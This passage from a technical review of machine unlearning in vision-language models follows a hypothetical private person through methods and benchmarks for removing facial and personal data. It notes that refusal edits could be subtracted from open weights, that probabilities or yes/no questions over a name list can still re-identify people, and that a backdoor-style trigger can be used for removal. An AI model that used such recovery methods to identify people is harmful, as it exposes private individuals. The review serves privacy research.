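where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a reference model, usually the model before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how quickly the updates weaken. The loss can't fall below zero. Each example's update is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight

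$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

Suppose the model originally gives "Moira Tansley" a probability of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. The weight starts at $2 \times 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 1$. Once the probability has dropped to 0.05, the weight is $2 \times 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) \approx 0.18$.

| Name's probability compared with the start | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta = 1$ | NPO, $\beta = 0.4$ |
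|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

With a smaller $\beta$, the weight falls more slowly and the method behaves more like gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, NPO moves away from the original model exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

After NPO was combined with training on the retain set, the model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors. A retrained model might also give such answers, so they count as success by the usual standard. But a model that has forgotten Tansley in this way might call her by another woman's name.

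Some tests also give NPO an advantage that a real developer wouldn't have. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a reference model trained only on the retain set. Training it took little compute because the paper's models had learned about 60 fictional people in a short round of fine-tuning. If Tansley's photo was in a model's original training data, a developer would have to retrain from scratch to produce that reference, and would then have no need for NPO.

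### Scrambling the model's internal vectors

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the vectors inside the model instead of its answers. It picks a layer partway through the model and minimises

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2+\gamma\,\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2.$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the vector that the layer computes for $x$, $u$ is a random vector, $c$ sets its length and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the retain set. The first term moves the vectors for the forget set toward the same random point, and the second keeps the vectors for the retain set where they were. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains that this blocks an answer because, if the vectors for two forgotten people reach the same point, the later layers receive the same input for both and must produce the same answer.

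Models that reason in writing before they answer create another problem. A model might write "this looks like Moira Tansley" in its reasoning and then say that it doesn't know. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from a text model and found that 19.7% of its reasoning texts still revealed relevant information. Their method, R2MU, adds two terms to the RMU loss:

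$$a\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|h_\theta(r_i)-c\,u\|^2+b\,\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\|h_\theta(q)-h_{\theta_0}(q)\|^2.$$

The texts $r_1,\dots,r_N$ are the model's own reasoning about a forget example (averaged over the forget set), $Q$ is a collection of worked maths solutions, and $a$ and $b$ set the strength of each term. The first term scrambles the model's reasoning about the forgotten material. The second preserves its general reasoning ability. Without the second term, the smaller of the two models tested got every question wrong on three reasoning benchmarks.

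Wang and colleagues designed R2MU for text. Sun and colleagues applied it to VLMs by converting image questions into a text format, and R2MU erased what the models had learned about everyone, including the people they were supposed to remember. Because the questions were converted, this result is weak evidence of how a version built for images would perform.

### Choosing which parts of the model to change

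Two methods built for VLMs try to limit the damage by changing only the parts that matter most for the person. MANU, from Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, looks for individual neurons. It runs the model on the forget and retain sets, both with images and with text alone, and gives each neuron $n$ a score:

$$S_n=\frac{I(F,n)}{I(R,n)+\epsilon}.$$

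$I$ measures the neuron's importance for a dataset, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an importance of 0.9 for the forget set and 0.3 for the retain set scores about 3. MANU sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

The importance measure adds up four quantities. One compares a neuron's average activity on inputs with images, $\bar{Z}_{\text{image}}$, with its average activity on text alone, $\bar{Z}_{\text{text}}$:

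$$\frac{|\bar{Z}_{\text{image}}-\bar{Z}_{\text{text}}|}{\bar{Z}_{\text{image}}+\bar{Z}_{\text{text}}+\epsilon}.$$

Two others make similar comparisons, one of how often the neuron is active and one of its squared activity. The fourth measures how much its activity varies. A neuron that responded equally to Tansley's photo and to written questions about her would score zero on three of the four, yet it might link her face to her name. This may be one reason MANU changed almost nothing when Sun and colleagues tested it, although they suggest that the knowledge is spread across too many neurons.

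MMUnlearner, from Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUnlearner*, selects individual weights. For each weight $\theta_i$, it asks how strongly a small change would affect the loss on questions about the person's photos ($T$), compared with the loss on everything the model should keep ($P$):

$$m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \dfrac{(\partial L(\theta_0;T)/\partial\theta_i)^2}{(\partial L(\theta_0;P)/\partial\theta_i)^2}\ge 1\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

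It then applies gradient difference, but the forgetting part changes only the weights where $m_i$ is 1. An earlier method, *SalUn* (2023), selected weights similarly for image classifiers and generators, but used only the forgetting loss to choose them.

MMUnlearner deliberately keeps the information about a person that the model learned from text. If it worked perfectly, the model would fail to recognise Tansley's face but could still answer a typed question about the secretary of Holmbeck Primary. That would stop the man if he had only her face, but if he could read the name on her lanyard, he could type it in and get the information that way. Liu and colleagues count such leftover text knowledge as a failure, so the same model could pass MMUnlearner's test and fail theirs.

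Sun and colleagues used MMUnlearner to change the language model's weights, the image encoder's weights, or both. None of the three options was consistently best. They had kept the encoder frozen while the models learned about the fictional people, so the facts had to be in the language model. Changing only the encoder could make it harder for the model to connect a face to those facts, but it couldn't delete them.

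The results for that version are also hard to explain. It cut the largest Qwen3-VL model's score on direct questions about the forgotten people from 98.57% to 19.52%. But a third of those questions came without an image, and a change confined to the encoder shouldn't have affected the answers to them, so other weights probably changed too.

### Removing people from an image encoder

In a backdoor attack, someone secretly trains a model to respond in a particular way to a trigger. Hintersdorf and colleagues applied this technique to CLIP, using a person's name or face as the trigger and something neutral as the response. In the text encoder, "Moira Tansley" would get the same vector as "a person". In the image encoder, her face would get a neutral vector, such as the average of the vectors for many faces.

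Let $E$ be the original encoder, $E'$ the copy that changes, $G$ a set of general images, $Z$ photos of the person and $t$ the neutral vector. The method minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\cos\big(E(x),E'(x)\big)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{x\in Z}\cos\big(t,E'(x)\big)+\mu\,\|\theta'-\theta\|.$$

The first term keeps general images where they were, the second moves the person's photos to the neutral vector, and the third keeps the new weights $\theta'$ close to the old ones. The numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the last two terms. Fine-tuning takes only a few minutes.

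Removing a name is easier than removing a face, because a face looks different depending on the angle and lighting. But most VLMs that use CLIP discard its text encoder, so only removing the face could help in those models. Even that might not work, because it changes the single vector that CLIP produces for a whole image, whereas VLMs generally use the vectors for separate patches.

The encoder also has to recognise Tansley to replace her vector. Anyone with access to the encoder could check whether it maps a photo to the neutral vector. If it does, the photo probably shows somebody who asked for removal.

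*SALMUBench* is a stricter test of encoders because it includes two CLIP models, one trained with data about 774 fictional people and one trained without it. The second serves as a true retrained model. Of the nine unlearning methods tested, fine-tuning on the same photos with neutral captions removed too little, and shuffling the captions damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods made the right caption almost impossible to retrieve and left general abilities nearly intact, but several of them also erased things they should have kept.

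The figures suggest that none of the methods affected only the people it was meant to forget. Before unlearning, the average similarity between a photo and its private caption was 0.32. A method called CLIPErase reduced it to 0.023 for the pairs to be forgotten and to 0.024 for people outside the forget set. The two figures were within 0.01 of each other for every method. CLIPErase also lowered similarity too far, since the model that had never seen the data scored 0.14. An unusually low similarity could itself reveal that someone had removed data.

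Editing a single fact would be narrower still. Tansley might not mind a model knowing her job but want it to forget her phone number. For half of the fictional people, Selvas-Sala and colleagues put only some of the facts in the forget set and checked whether the others survived. The others lost about as much similarity as the facts the methods were meant to remove. These tests used CLIP, and a VLM that writes its answers might behave differently.

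### An edit that makes the model refuse

Zhang, Akkus and colleagues (2026), in *Defeating Cerberus*, edit a VLM's weights to protect personal data in general, not to remove anyone in particular. They gave the language model sentences with and without personal data, introduced as containing "sensitive" or "no private" information, and recorded its internal vectors at each layer. They then found the direction $v_l$ along which the differences between the two groups varied most at layer $l$, and added a multiple of it to the weights of several later layers:

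$$W_l^{\text{new}}=W_l+c\,v_l.$$

The number $c$ sets the strength of the edit. The model keeps answering if $c$ is too small and starts refusing harmless requests if $c$ is too large. The edit needs no further training and doesn't slow the model down.

Across three models and two sets of images, the edited models refused 93.3% of requests for personal data on average, compared with under 2% before editing. In one test they refused at most 1.3% of unrelated questions, but in another they refused up to 6.5% of harmless questions about scanned documents.

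This method strengthens refusal rather than removing the ability to identify people. The addresses, emails and phone numbers were printed in the test images, some of them next to a celebrity's face, so the models only had to read them and there was no stored association to delete. Zhang and colleagues say the method amplifies what a model can already do and fails if the model has never learned to refuse harmful requests. They also counted nonsensical answers as refusals, so the 93.3% may include some of those. Someone with access to the model's weights could probably find the same direction and subtract it.

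Still, such an edit could protect Tansley without anyone having to find her data, which unlearning requires, and it might stop a model from reading out her lanyard. But the tests didn't ask the models to name a person from their face alone. In some failures, a model combined the person's appearance with their printed name to guess where they lived.

### Finding the data to delete

Unlearning needs a forget set, and in benchmarks the researchers know what belongs in it because they added that information to the training data themselves. Ma and colleagues point out that real private information is rare in training data and that developers don't know where it is. Tansley's developer could search the captions for her name and find the bowls club photo. Like a name filter, that search would miss photos whose captions mention only her job and photos in which she stands unnamed in the back row.

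To find those images of her, the developer would need a photo of her to compare with billions of training images, which would mean running a mass face search for a woman who had asked not to be recognisable. A company that had fine-tuned somebody else's open model might not have the original training data to search.

The developer could skip the search and ask Tansley for photos. The backdoor method is meant to work on pictures of a person that were not used in the fine-tuning, so new photos might be enough. But Tansley, who had one captioned photo online, would then have to send the developer several more, probably with proof of her identity, because without it anyone could have a politician removed. The developer would also have to keep the photos, or face templates made from them, if it wanted to remove her from its next model too.

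## Do unlearned models pass direct tests of forgetting?

To check whether a model has forgotten someone, a tester has to know what it had learned about that person, which is usually impossible to establish for a real private individual. If the model can't name a woman in a photo after unlearning, it may never have learned her name, and if it gets her job right, it may have guessed from a crest on her jumper. Researchers therefore invent people, train a model on facts about them and then try to make it forget some of them. This keeps real people's private details out of the experiment and makes it practical to train a comparison model that never saw the people to be forgotten.

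### Four hundred invented people

Ma and colleagues built the FIUBench benchmark around 400 computer-generated faces. They sorted about 126,000 such faces into 400 clusters by appearance and took one from each, so that no two people would look too similar. They gave each face a name, address, phone number, job and income, and randomly assigned it a health record and a criminal record. One of these people is Gina Silva, a 31-year-old astronomer with high blood pressure and a charge of petty theft from a chain store. They then used GPT-4o to write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each person, 8,000 in all.

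The researchers fine-tuned two VLMs on these answers, LLaVA-Phi (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion). Before fine-tuning, the models answered almost none of the questions correctly. Afterwards, another AI model graded LLaVA-Phi's answers at 85.8 out of 100. The researchers then used four unlearning methods to remove what the models had learned about 20 of the 400 people (5%), and compared the resulting models with a model fine-tuned only on the other 380.

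They measured forgetting in several ways. Keyword match is the share of the correct answer's keywords, such as "Gina Silva", that appear in the model's answer. A second measure repeats this with three rewordings of each question. The membership inference test looks at probabilities instead. It takes the least likely tokens in an answer, $M$, and averages their log-probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{a_i\in M}\log p(a_i\mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}).$$

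If a model has learned an answer, even the hardest words in it should be fairly likely. A higher published score means that more of the knowledge remains. Utility is the average of the quality of the model's answers about the other 380 people and its accuracy on general image tests.

The table shows the results for LLaVA-Phi. A model that had forgotten perfectly would match the first row.

| Method | Utility | Keyword match | Reworded questions | Membership inference |
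|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 88.6 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 14.0 | 15.4 | 13.0 |
| Gradient difference | 61.6 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 12.6 |
| KL minimisation | 78.2 | 41.2 | 46.8 | 42.1 |
| Preference optimisation | 64.5 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 64.2 |

Gradient ascent came close to the retrained model on all three measures of forgetting but had less than half its utility. Its answers about the people it should have remembered scored 10.0, compared with 83.3 for the retrained model, so it had forgotten nearly everyone. KL minimisation preserved much more but still produced 41.2% of the keywords about the people it was supposed to forget.

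These scores depend on when the researchers stopped the unlearning. Any of the methods can erase the forget set completely if it runs for long enough, but that can wreck the model, so Ma and colleagues stopped early. When they required a model to keep 80% of its performance, the best method removed only about 60% of the private knowledge.

The results also varied between models. On Llama 3.2 Vision, KL minimisation removed nearly all the knowledge, as measured by the membership inference test, but utility fell to 52.4. Gradient ascent cut the same model's utility to 11.7 and its score on the general image tests to zero.

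### Refusal can hide what a model still knows

Preference optimisation, which trains the model to refuse questions about the forget set, had the lowest keyword match and the highest membership inference score. Its keyword match of 6.9% was about half that of the retrained model, which had never seen these people but presumably got some details right by guessing. The model trained to refuse didn't guess, but it still assigned the correct answers a much higher probability than it should have. Llama 3.2 Vision showed the same pattern. Its keyword match was 0.3%, and its membership inference score was 42.3, compared with 12.2 for its retrained version.

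It is not entirely clear what the membership inference test measured. Ma and colleagues say they applied it to "the generated answer", which probably means the answer that GPT-4o wrote for the dataset. If it means the model's own response, a refusal the model was trained to give could score highly without revealing any knowledge of the person.

If the first reading is right, refusal is a poor substitute for removal when someone has access to the model's probabilities. The man on the train might get only a refusal from an app. But if he could download the model and had the school's staff list, he could check which name the model assigned the highest probability for his photo.

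Refusal training also lowered LLaVA-Phi's grade on questions about the 380 people it was supposed to remember, to 33.6. Some of the drop may have come from the model refusing to answer questions about these people rather than forgetting them.

### Changing one part of the model

Ma and colleagues also tested whether it matters which part of LLaVA-Phi an unlearning method changes. They used gradient difference for all four versions in the table.

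| Parts changed | Utility | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder and connector | 58.1 | 16.5 |
| Connector | 61.0 | 12.6 |
| Language model | 64.8 | 18.8 |
| Connector and language model | 61.6 | 13.0 |

Changing only the language model preserved the most utility but removed the least information. Changing only the connector brought the membership inference score almost down to the retrained model's 12.3. The connector is a small part of the model and seems unlikely to have held all of Silva's medical and criminal history. More likely, those facts were still in the language model, but the model no longer retrieved them from a photo of her face. FIUBench can't test this because all its questions come with a photo.

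A real developer might not have the exact questions and answers used to train the model about a person. To simulate this, the researchers instead used written descriptions of each person as the forget set. Utility was higher, at 73.5, but the membership inference score was 50.1, so much of the knowledge remained. Tansley's developer would be in a similar position if it had her details but not the training examples that contained them.

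Removing only 1% of the people (four of the 400) was harder than removing 5%. This is worrying for someone like Tansley, whose request would concern one person. At 10%, gradient ascent methods could erase everything about the forget set, but utility fell to around 20.

However, the smaller forget set may have led to too little training. In the published settings, each update used 128 questions and the model went through the forget set eight times. Four people have only 80 questions, so the model would get about eight updates, compared with around fifty for 40 people. If the same settings applied to every group, the experiment can't show whether a few people are harder to forget or just needed more updates.

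### Forgetting a face but not a name

Other benchmarks include questions without photos. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark with 14 questions about each of 500 invented people, half with a photo and half in text only. The benchmark also includes 153 celebrities, to check whether unlearning damages what the model knows about real people.

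When gradient ascent was used to make LLaVA-1.5-7B forget 5% of a set of invented people, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about that 5% fell from 51.70% to 44.40%. Its accuracy on the people it should have remembered fell almost as much, from 46.11% to 39.09%, which is more like general damage than selective forgetting. The model had answered only about half of the questions correctly before unlearning, so the test had limited room to show an effect.

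Liu and colleagues found that unlearning with photos worked better on multiple-choice questions that included photos. Unlearning with text alone worked better when the model had to write an answer or fill in a blank, even if the question included a photo. Text-only unlearning also did more damage to what the model wrote about people it was not meant to forget, which may explain part of its apparent success.

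*UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used profiles of 500 invented and 153 real people, and turned each fact into two questions, one with a photo and one without. It found that after unlearning, a model could fail one kind of question about a fact but still answer the other. Unlearning with both kinds of question reduced this gap.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide clearer figures in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*. They tested 139 real concepts, including people and landmarks, that the models had learned before any fine-tuning by the researchers. They also chose suitable training settings for each method and scored it on examples not used for unlearning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one type of question. The SCRUB method trains a model to imitate its original version on the retain set and to differ from it on the forget set.

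| Model | Forget set, with photo | Forget set, text only | Retain set, with photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 88.82 | 86.32 | 86.69 |
| After RMU | 2.48 | 83.91 | 84.34 |
| After SCRUB | 3.07 | 41.22 | 84.11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 74.86 | 79.89 | 72.29 |
| After KL minimisation | 47.26 | 30.81 | 68.87 |
| After gradient difference | 4.33 | 0.00 | 48.49 |

RMU almost eliminated Qwen3-VL's correct answers to questions with photos but barely reduced its correct answers to text-only questions. In LLaVA, KL minimisation reduced correct answers more for text-only questions than for those with photos. After KL minimisation, a model might still recognise Tansley's face even if it passed a text-only test of forgetting.

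SCRUB's result is encouraging because Qwen3-VL kept nearly all its accuracy on the retain set. It suggests that some poor scores in earlier benchmarks came from older models or badly chosen settings. But Chew and colleagues measured only the model's answers here, not whether the underlying knowledge remained in the model.

In *CLEAR*, Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) tested whether results on text or images alone can predict how well an unlearning method will work on a VLM. They gave faces to 200 fictional authors from an existing text benchmark, produced 3,770 captioned images, and ranked methods by how much each removed. The rankings for text alone correlated with the VLM rankings at 0.7, but those for images alone correlated at only 0.2. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a method that works well on an image classifier will also work well on a VLM.

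The best of the 11 methods in CLEAR, DPO, came fairly close to a retrained model. DPO is a form of preference optimisation that teaches the model to prefer "I don't know". It reduced a combined score for remaining knowledge from 0.35 to 0.22, compared with 0.19 for the retrained model. Its score on the retain set was 0.48, against 0.51.

Four other methods scored zero on both the forget set and the retain set. Dontsov and colleagues used the same settings for every method, which may have been far too aggressive for some of them. Their paper also gives gradient difference a retain score of 0.00 in one set of results and 0.51 in another, so at least one may be wrong. Huo and colleagues note that CLEAR's images of the same author can look inconsistent, which makes it harder for a model to learn the face consistently and for researchers to interpret its removal.

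### What happens to everyone else

Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can still identify other people, and the damage is especially clear in *PEBench*. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed each of 200 invented people in 40 scenes, such as a concert, and trained LLaVA to name the people. They then tried six methods of removing 20 of them.

All six methods stopped the model from naming the invented people it was meant to forget at least 98.89% of the time, including in images not used for unlearning. But the model's accuracy on the other invented people fell from 97.53% to between 3.89% and 21.48%. The retrained model scored 96.38% on them, so a model can identify one group without the other. All six methods would have appeared successful if the researchers had tested only the people to be forgotten.

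The new images matter because unlearning may affect only the pictures used for it. FIUBench has one image per person, so a model could pass by learning to treat that image differently. The man on the train would have a new photo of Tansley, with different lighting and a different expression. Chew and colleagues found that methods often appeared more effective on the training examples than on new ones, and that this gap was much larger for questions with images than for text-only questions.

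They also found that changing the learning rate can reverse which method works better. On LLaVA, at a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU worked much better than KL minimisation, which had almost no effect. At 0.00005, KL minimisation was clearly better. A benchmark that uses the same settings for every method may therefore mostly measure which method suits those settings.

### Are invented people a fair test?

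The biggest doubt about these benchmarks concerns how the models learned about the people. In every benchmark of invented people described so far, the researchers added the facts by fine-tuning a finished model. If Tansley's photo was in the original training data, the model learned to link her face and name alongside everything else it learned. Two other unlearning benchmarks raise the same concern. *Behemoth* (2026) suggests that a model may store fine-tuned facts differently from those learned in its original training, and *PULSE* (2025) suggests that they may be easier or harder to remove.

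Direct comparisons suggest that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove than facts a model knew before fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues applied negative preference optimisation to real faces that a model already knew and to invented faces they had taught it. With the same settings, accuracy on the invented faces collapsed within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. They saw the same difference with landmarks, and on both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion by comparing celebrities with invented people in a text model.

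PEBench's results fit this too. Some methods reduced recognition of the remaining invented people to 21.48% or less, but recognition of real celebrities and well-known characters was still between 71.64% and 86.64% with those methods.

Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. A developer can remove fine-tuned facts at no cost to the model's earlier knowledge by going back to the weights from before fine-tuning. For facts from the original training, there is no earlier version to restore. Suppose a score for the unwanted knowledge has to fall by $\gamma$. Under certain assumptions, the score for other knowledge must then fall by at least

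$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}>0.$$

The bound follows from two assumptions about moving the weights by a distance $d$. The first score falls by at most $Kd$, so lowering it by $\gamma$ requires moving the weights at least $\gamma/K$. The second score falls by at least $\mu d^2/2-\varepsilon_0 d$, where $\mu$ describes how quickly other knowledge suffers as the weights move and $\varepsilon_0$ allows for a small initial improvement.

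The second condition is hard to meet because a model has billions of weights, and some ways of changing them may hardly affect anything else. Restoring the old weights would remove fine-tuned facts, but in FIUBench it would also erase what the model learned about the 380 people it was supposed to remember. The argument explains why facts learned in pretraining might be harder to remove, but the experiments are better evidence that they are.

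For *SALMUBench*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, Selvas-Sala and colleagues mixed about 60,000 images and captions of 774 invented people into CLIP's training data from the start, instead of adding them later by fine-tuning. The model saw each image 32 times, with an average of about 78 images per person. Even before unlearning, it chose the right name from several hundred for only 8.4% of the test images, compared with 1.1% for a model trained without this data.

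CLIPErase reduced the 8.4% to zero. It had side effects on the other invented people, but accuracy on ordinary image classification fell only from 63.8% to 63.4%. The invented people all had generated photos and similar captions, which may have made them easy to suppress as a group. When the researchers applied unlearning methods to the model that had never seen the invented people, its general performance still got worse.

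Testing on real public figures avoids the problem of artificial data. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) presents a benchmark of real-world knowledge and describes another, PPU-Bench, that uses what models already know about public figures. But public figures appear far too often in training data to stand in for Tansley. FIUBench's invented people are also a poor match for her, because the model trained ten times on 20 answers about each of them.

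Her name might be easier to remove than a celebrity's because the model learned it so weakly, but it might also be harder to remove without side effects because little distinguishes it from what the model knows about other bowls champions. None of these benchmarks tests a person whom a large VLM saw once or twice during pretraining. Such a test would also need a way to detect what was left. Sun and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks don't check whether separate remaining clues can be combined to identify someone.

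## Can a person be recovered after unlearning?

After unlearning, a model might fail to name Moira Tansley from her photo but still give her name when asked "Who is the secretary of Holmbeck Primary?" It might also confirm that a photo of her and a payslip with the name blacked out belong to the same woman. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, IDUnlearn-Bench, to test for this kind of remaining knowledge.

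### Four tests of what remains

The benchmark's 60 invented people were developed from *MultiPriv* (2025), an earlier benchmark by several of the same researchers. MultiPriv tested how well more than 50 VLMs could link scattered information about one person, but it did not test unlearning. It found that the privacy risk came mainly from the models' reasoning rather than perception alone.

Each invented person in IDUnlearn-Bench has 25 facts and about 24 images, including six views of the face, four fingerprints, and travel, financial, employment and medical records. Sun and colleagues taught six open VLMs about all 60 people with 10,050 direct questions and answers. They then tried to remove either one person or five, using seven families of unlearning methods, and checked the results with 4,860 new questions. The table shows the four kinds of question, with Tansley as the example.

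| Test | Questions per person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute access | 42 | "What is Moira Tansley's address?", or a photo of her with "Where does this person live?" |
| Identity access | 22 | "Who lives at 4 Mill Lane?", or a payslip without a name and "Whose payslip is this?" |
| Identity binding | 8 | A photo of her and a medical record, with "Do these belong to the same person?" |
| Identity reconstruction | 9 | "Which of Moira Tansley's friends is a nurse?" |

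Attribute access means producing a fact about a given person, and identity access means identifying a person from a fact, document or picture. Reconstruction means combining a relationship with other clues, often to name somebody the person knows. The models' training included direct questions but no reverse questions, masked documents, binding or reconstruction. A response counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it.

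### What the models still knew

MMUnlearner, a method that changes only the weights most closely tied to the forgotten people's photos, best separated forgotten people from retained ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models when five people were to be forgotten. "Untaught" means the original model, which had never seen any of the invented people.

| Model | Attribute access | Identity access | Binding | Reconstruction | Attribute access, retained people |
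|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untaught | 10.48 | 20.91 | 0.00 | 24.44 | 9.52 |
| Taught | 98.57 | 70.00 | 100.00 | 71.11 | 100.00 |
| After language-side MMUnlearner | 44.76 | 49.09 | 100.00 | 75.56 | 93.68 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untaught | 8.10 | 13.64 | 0.00 | 28.89 | 7.66 |
| Taught | 98.57 | 70.00 | 65.00 | 71.11 | 100.00 |
| After vision-side MMUnlearner | 19.52 | 15.45 | 10.00 | 31.11 | 62.81 |
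| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untaught | 13.33 | 29.09 | 100.00 | 62.22 | 9.96 |
| Taught | 98.57 | 70.00 | 100.00 | 75.56 | 99.74 |
| After vision-side MMUnlearner | 25.71 | 9.09 | 100.00 | 13.33 | 93.90 |

On Qwen3-VL-4B, direct recall about the forgotten people fell from 98.57% to 44.76%, but reconstruction stayed high, at 71.11% before unlearning and 75.56% after, a difference of only two correct answers out of 45. Testing only direct questions would have made the method look much more effective than it was.

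Sun and colleagues also tested reverse questions, using pairs of a person and a fact that the taught model had known in both directions. After unlearning, the 4B model could still go from the person to the fact for 40% of these pairs, and from the fact to the person for all of them. The percentages would fit a sample of about 25 pairs, which is small. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same version of the method blocked every question from the fact to the person, but the model could still go from the person to the fact for 20% of the pairs. Testing only one direction therefore can't establish that the model has lost the link between a person and a fact.

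Recovery also depends on how the question refers to the person. After language-side MMUnlearner, Qwen3-VL-2B gave the right fact 24.64% of the time when given the person's name, 55.07% when given their face and 40.58% when given their fingerprint. At least one of the three produced the right answer for 71.01% of the facts. The man on the train would query the model with Tansley's face, so a test that used only her name would understate what he could find out.

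Blacking out the name on a document made little difference. Averaged over the MMUnlearner versions, the models still identified the person in 51.85% of the masked or contextual cases they had got right before unlearning, compared with 53.88% when the question contained an explicit identifier. However, the masked documents were otherwise identical to the originals, so a model may have recognised a picture it had trained on.

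Some of what the models seem to remember may be guesswork. Across the MMUnlearner versions, at least one route led to the right gender for every forgotten person, the right medication for 98.67% and the right ID number for 30.67%. A model can usually tell someone's gender from their face, and 41 of the 60 people took no medication. The scoring rule could also accept "female" as correct for a man, because the word contains "male". But nobody can guess an ID number, so the 30.67% is strong evidence that some private facts survived.

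Reconstruction can also draw on information about other people. If Tansley asks a developer to remove her but her friend doesn't, the friend's profile may still mention her, and training on the retain set could preserve the link between them. Removing that link would change the model's information about the friend, who made no request.

### What should an unlearned model score?

A model that has completely forgotten someone will still guess some answers correctly, so its scores should be compared with the untaught model's rather than with zero. By that standard, vision-side MMUnlearner nearly succeeded on Qwen3-VL-8B. Identity access fell to 15.45% (13.64% for the untaught model), and reconstruction fell to 31.11% (28.89%). But recall about the people the model was meant to retain also fell, from 100% to 62.81%.

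LLaVA-1.5-7B lost much less, with recall about retained people still at 93.90%. Its identity access and reconstruction scores for the forgotten people fell below those of the untaught model. The untaught model answered 62.22% of the reconstruction questions correctly, so many of them must be easy to guess. After unlearning, the model answered only 13.33% correctly, so something may have been removed.

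A model taught about only the other 55 people would be a better standard than the untaught model. It would learn how the benchmark phrases its answers and that most people take no medication, so it would probably guess better. Sun and colleagues trained such a model as a reference for one of the methods but did not include its scores in the comparison.

The figures for the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, are harder to use. The untaught version's reconstruction score for retained people is reported as 56.69% in the one-person experiment and 26.77% in the five-person experiment. The model was the same and the questions were almost the same, so one of these figures is probably wrong. If the higher one is right, some of the 2B model's reconstruction scores after unlearning were no better than guessing.

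Each binding question asked whether two pieces of evidence belonged to the same forgotten person, and the correct answer was always yes. A model that became more inclined to say yes would therefore score higher without remembering anything. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to all 480 binding questions before it had learned about any of these people. On the 2B model, all three versions of MMUnlearner raised the rate of yes answers from 42.5% to between 70% and 92.5%, but this increase may reflect a greater tendency to say yes rather than memory of the people.

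A bias towards answering yes probably explains much of the 2B model's rise too, because its binding score also rose for the retained people, from 34.09% to between 54.32% and 74.32%. But it doesn't explain why language-side MMUnlearner on the 8B model raised binding for the forgotten people, from 65% to 77.5%, while lowering it for the retained people, from 52.27% to 30.23%. The rise for the forgotten people is only five questions out of 40. Adding mismatched pairs to the test would show whether the models were recognising people or just answering yes.

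Some binding questions, such as whether two photos show the same person, don't test memory, because a model retrained without Tansley's data might still match two photos of her. If the model links her face to a medical record that doesn't show her face, that is better evidence that it has stored an association.

Most of the other methods hardly changed the models. On Qwen3-VL-4B, gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation, NPO and MANU all left direct recall about the people the model was meant to forget at 80% or higher. Sun and colleagues ran the first four for a single pass at one learning rate. Chew and colleagues found that results can depend heavily on the learning rate, so these methods may have needed stronger updates.

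Removing one person often left less information behind than removing five. After language-side MMUnlearner removed one person from the 4B model, direct recall about that person was 23.81% and reconstruction was 11.11%. But recall about everyone else fell to 68.64%, compared with 93.68% when the method removed five people. In that experiment, Tansley would be easier to forget, but the model would also forget more about people who wanted it to remember them.

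### Yes-or-no questions about real people

*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used ten celebrities whom a small Qwen model could already name without extra training, and tried to remove its ability to identify three of them. After unlearning with MMUnlearner, the model never named the three when asked who was in a photo. But when the question gave the correct name and asked whether the photo showed that person, it still answered yes 41% of the time. A man with the staff list of Tansley's school could ask about each name in turn.

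A method that changes only the image encoder, developed earlier by some of the same researchers, did better. The model failed to name the forgotten celebrities 99.67% of the time and did not confirm their names 96% of the time. It still recognised the others more than 99% of the time on both kinds of test. Because it kept saying yes for the people it was meant to remember, a general reluctance to say yes can't explain the result. However, the experiment covered only three forgotten people and used 500 photos of each, far more than any developer would have of Tansley.

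Lin and colleagues also added hints to the prompt, such as a person's profession, that didn't by themselves identify anyone. With some methods, the hints made the model name people it had apparently forgotten. This didn't happen with MMUnlearner or the encoder method.

### Does forgetting survive further training?

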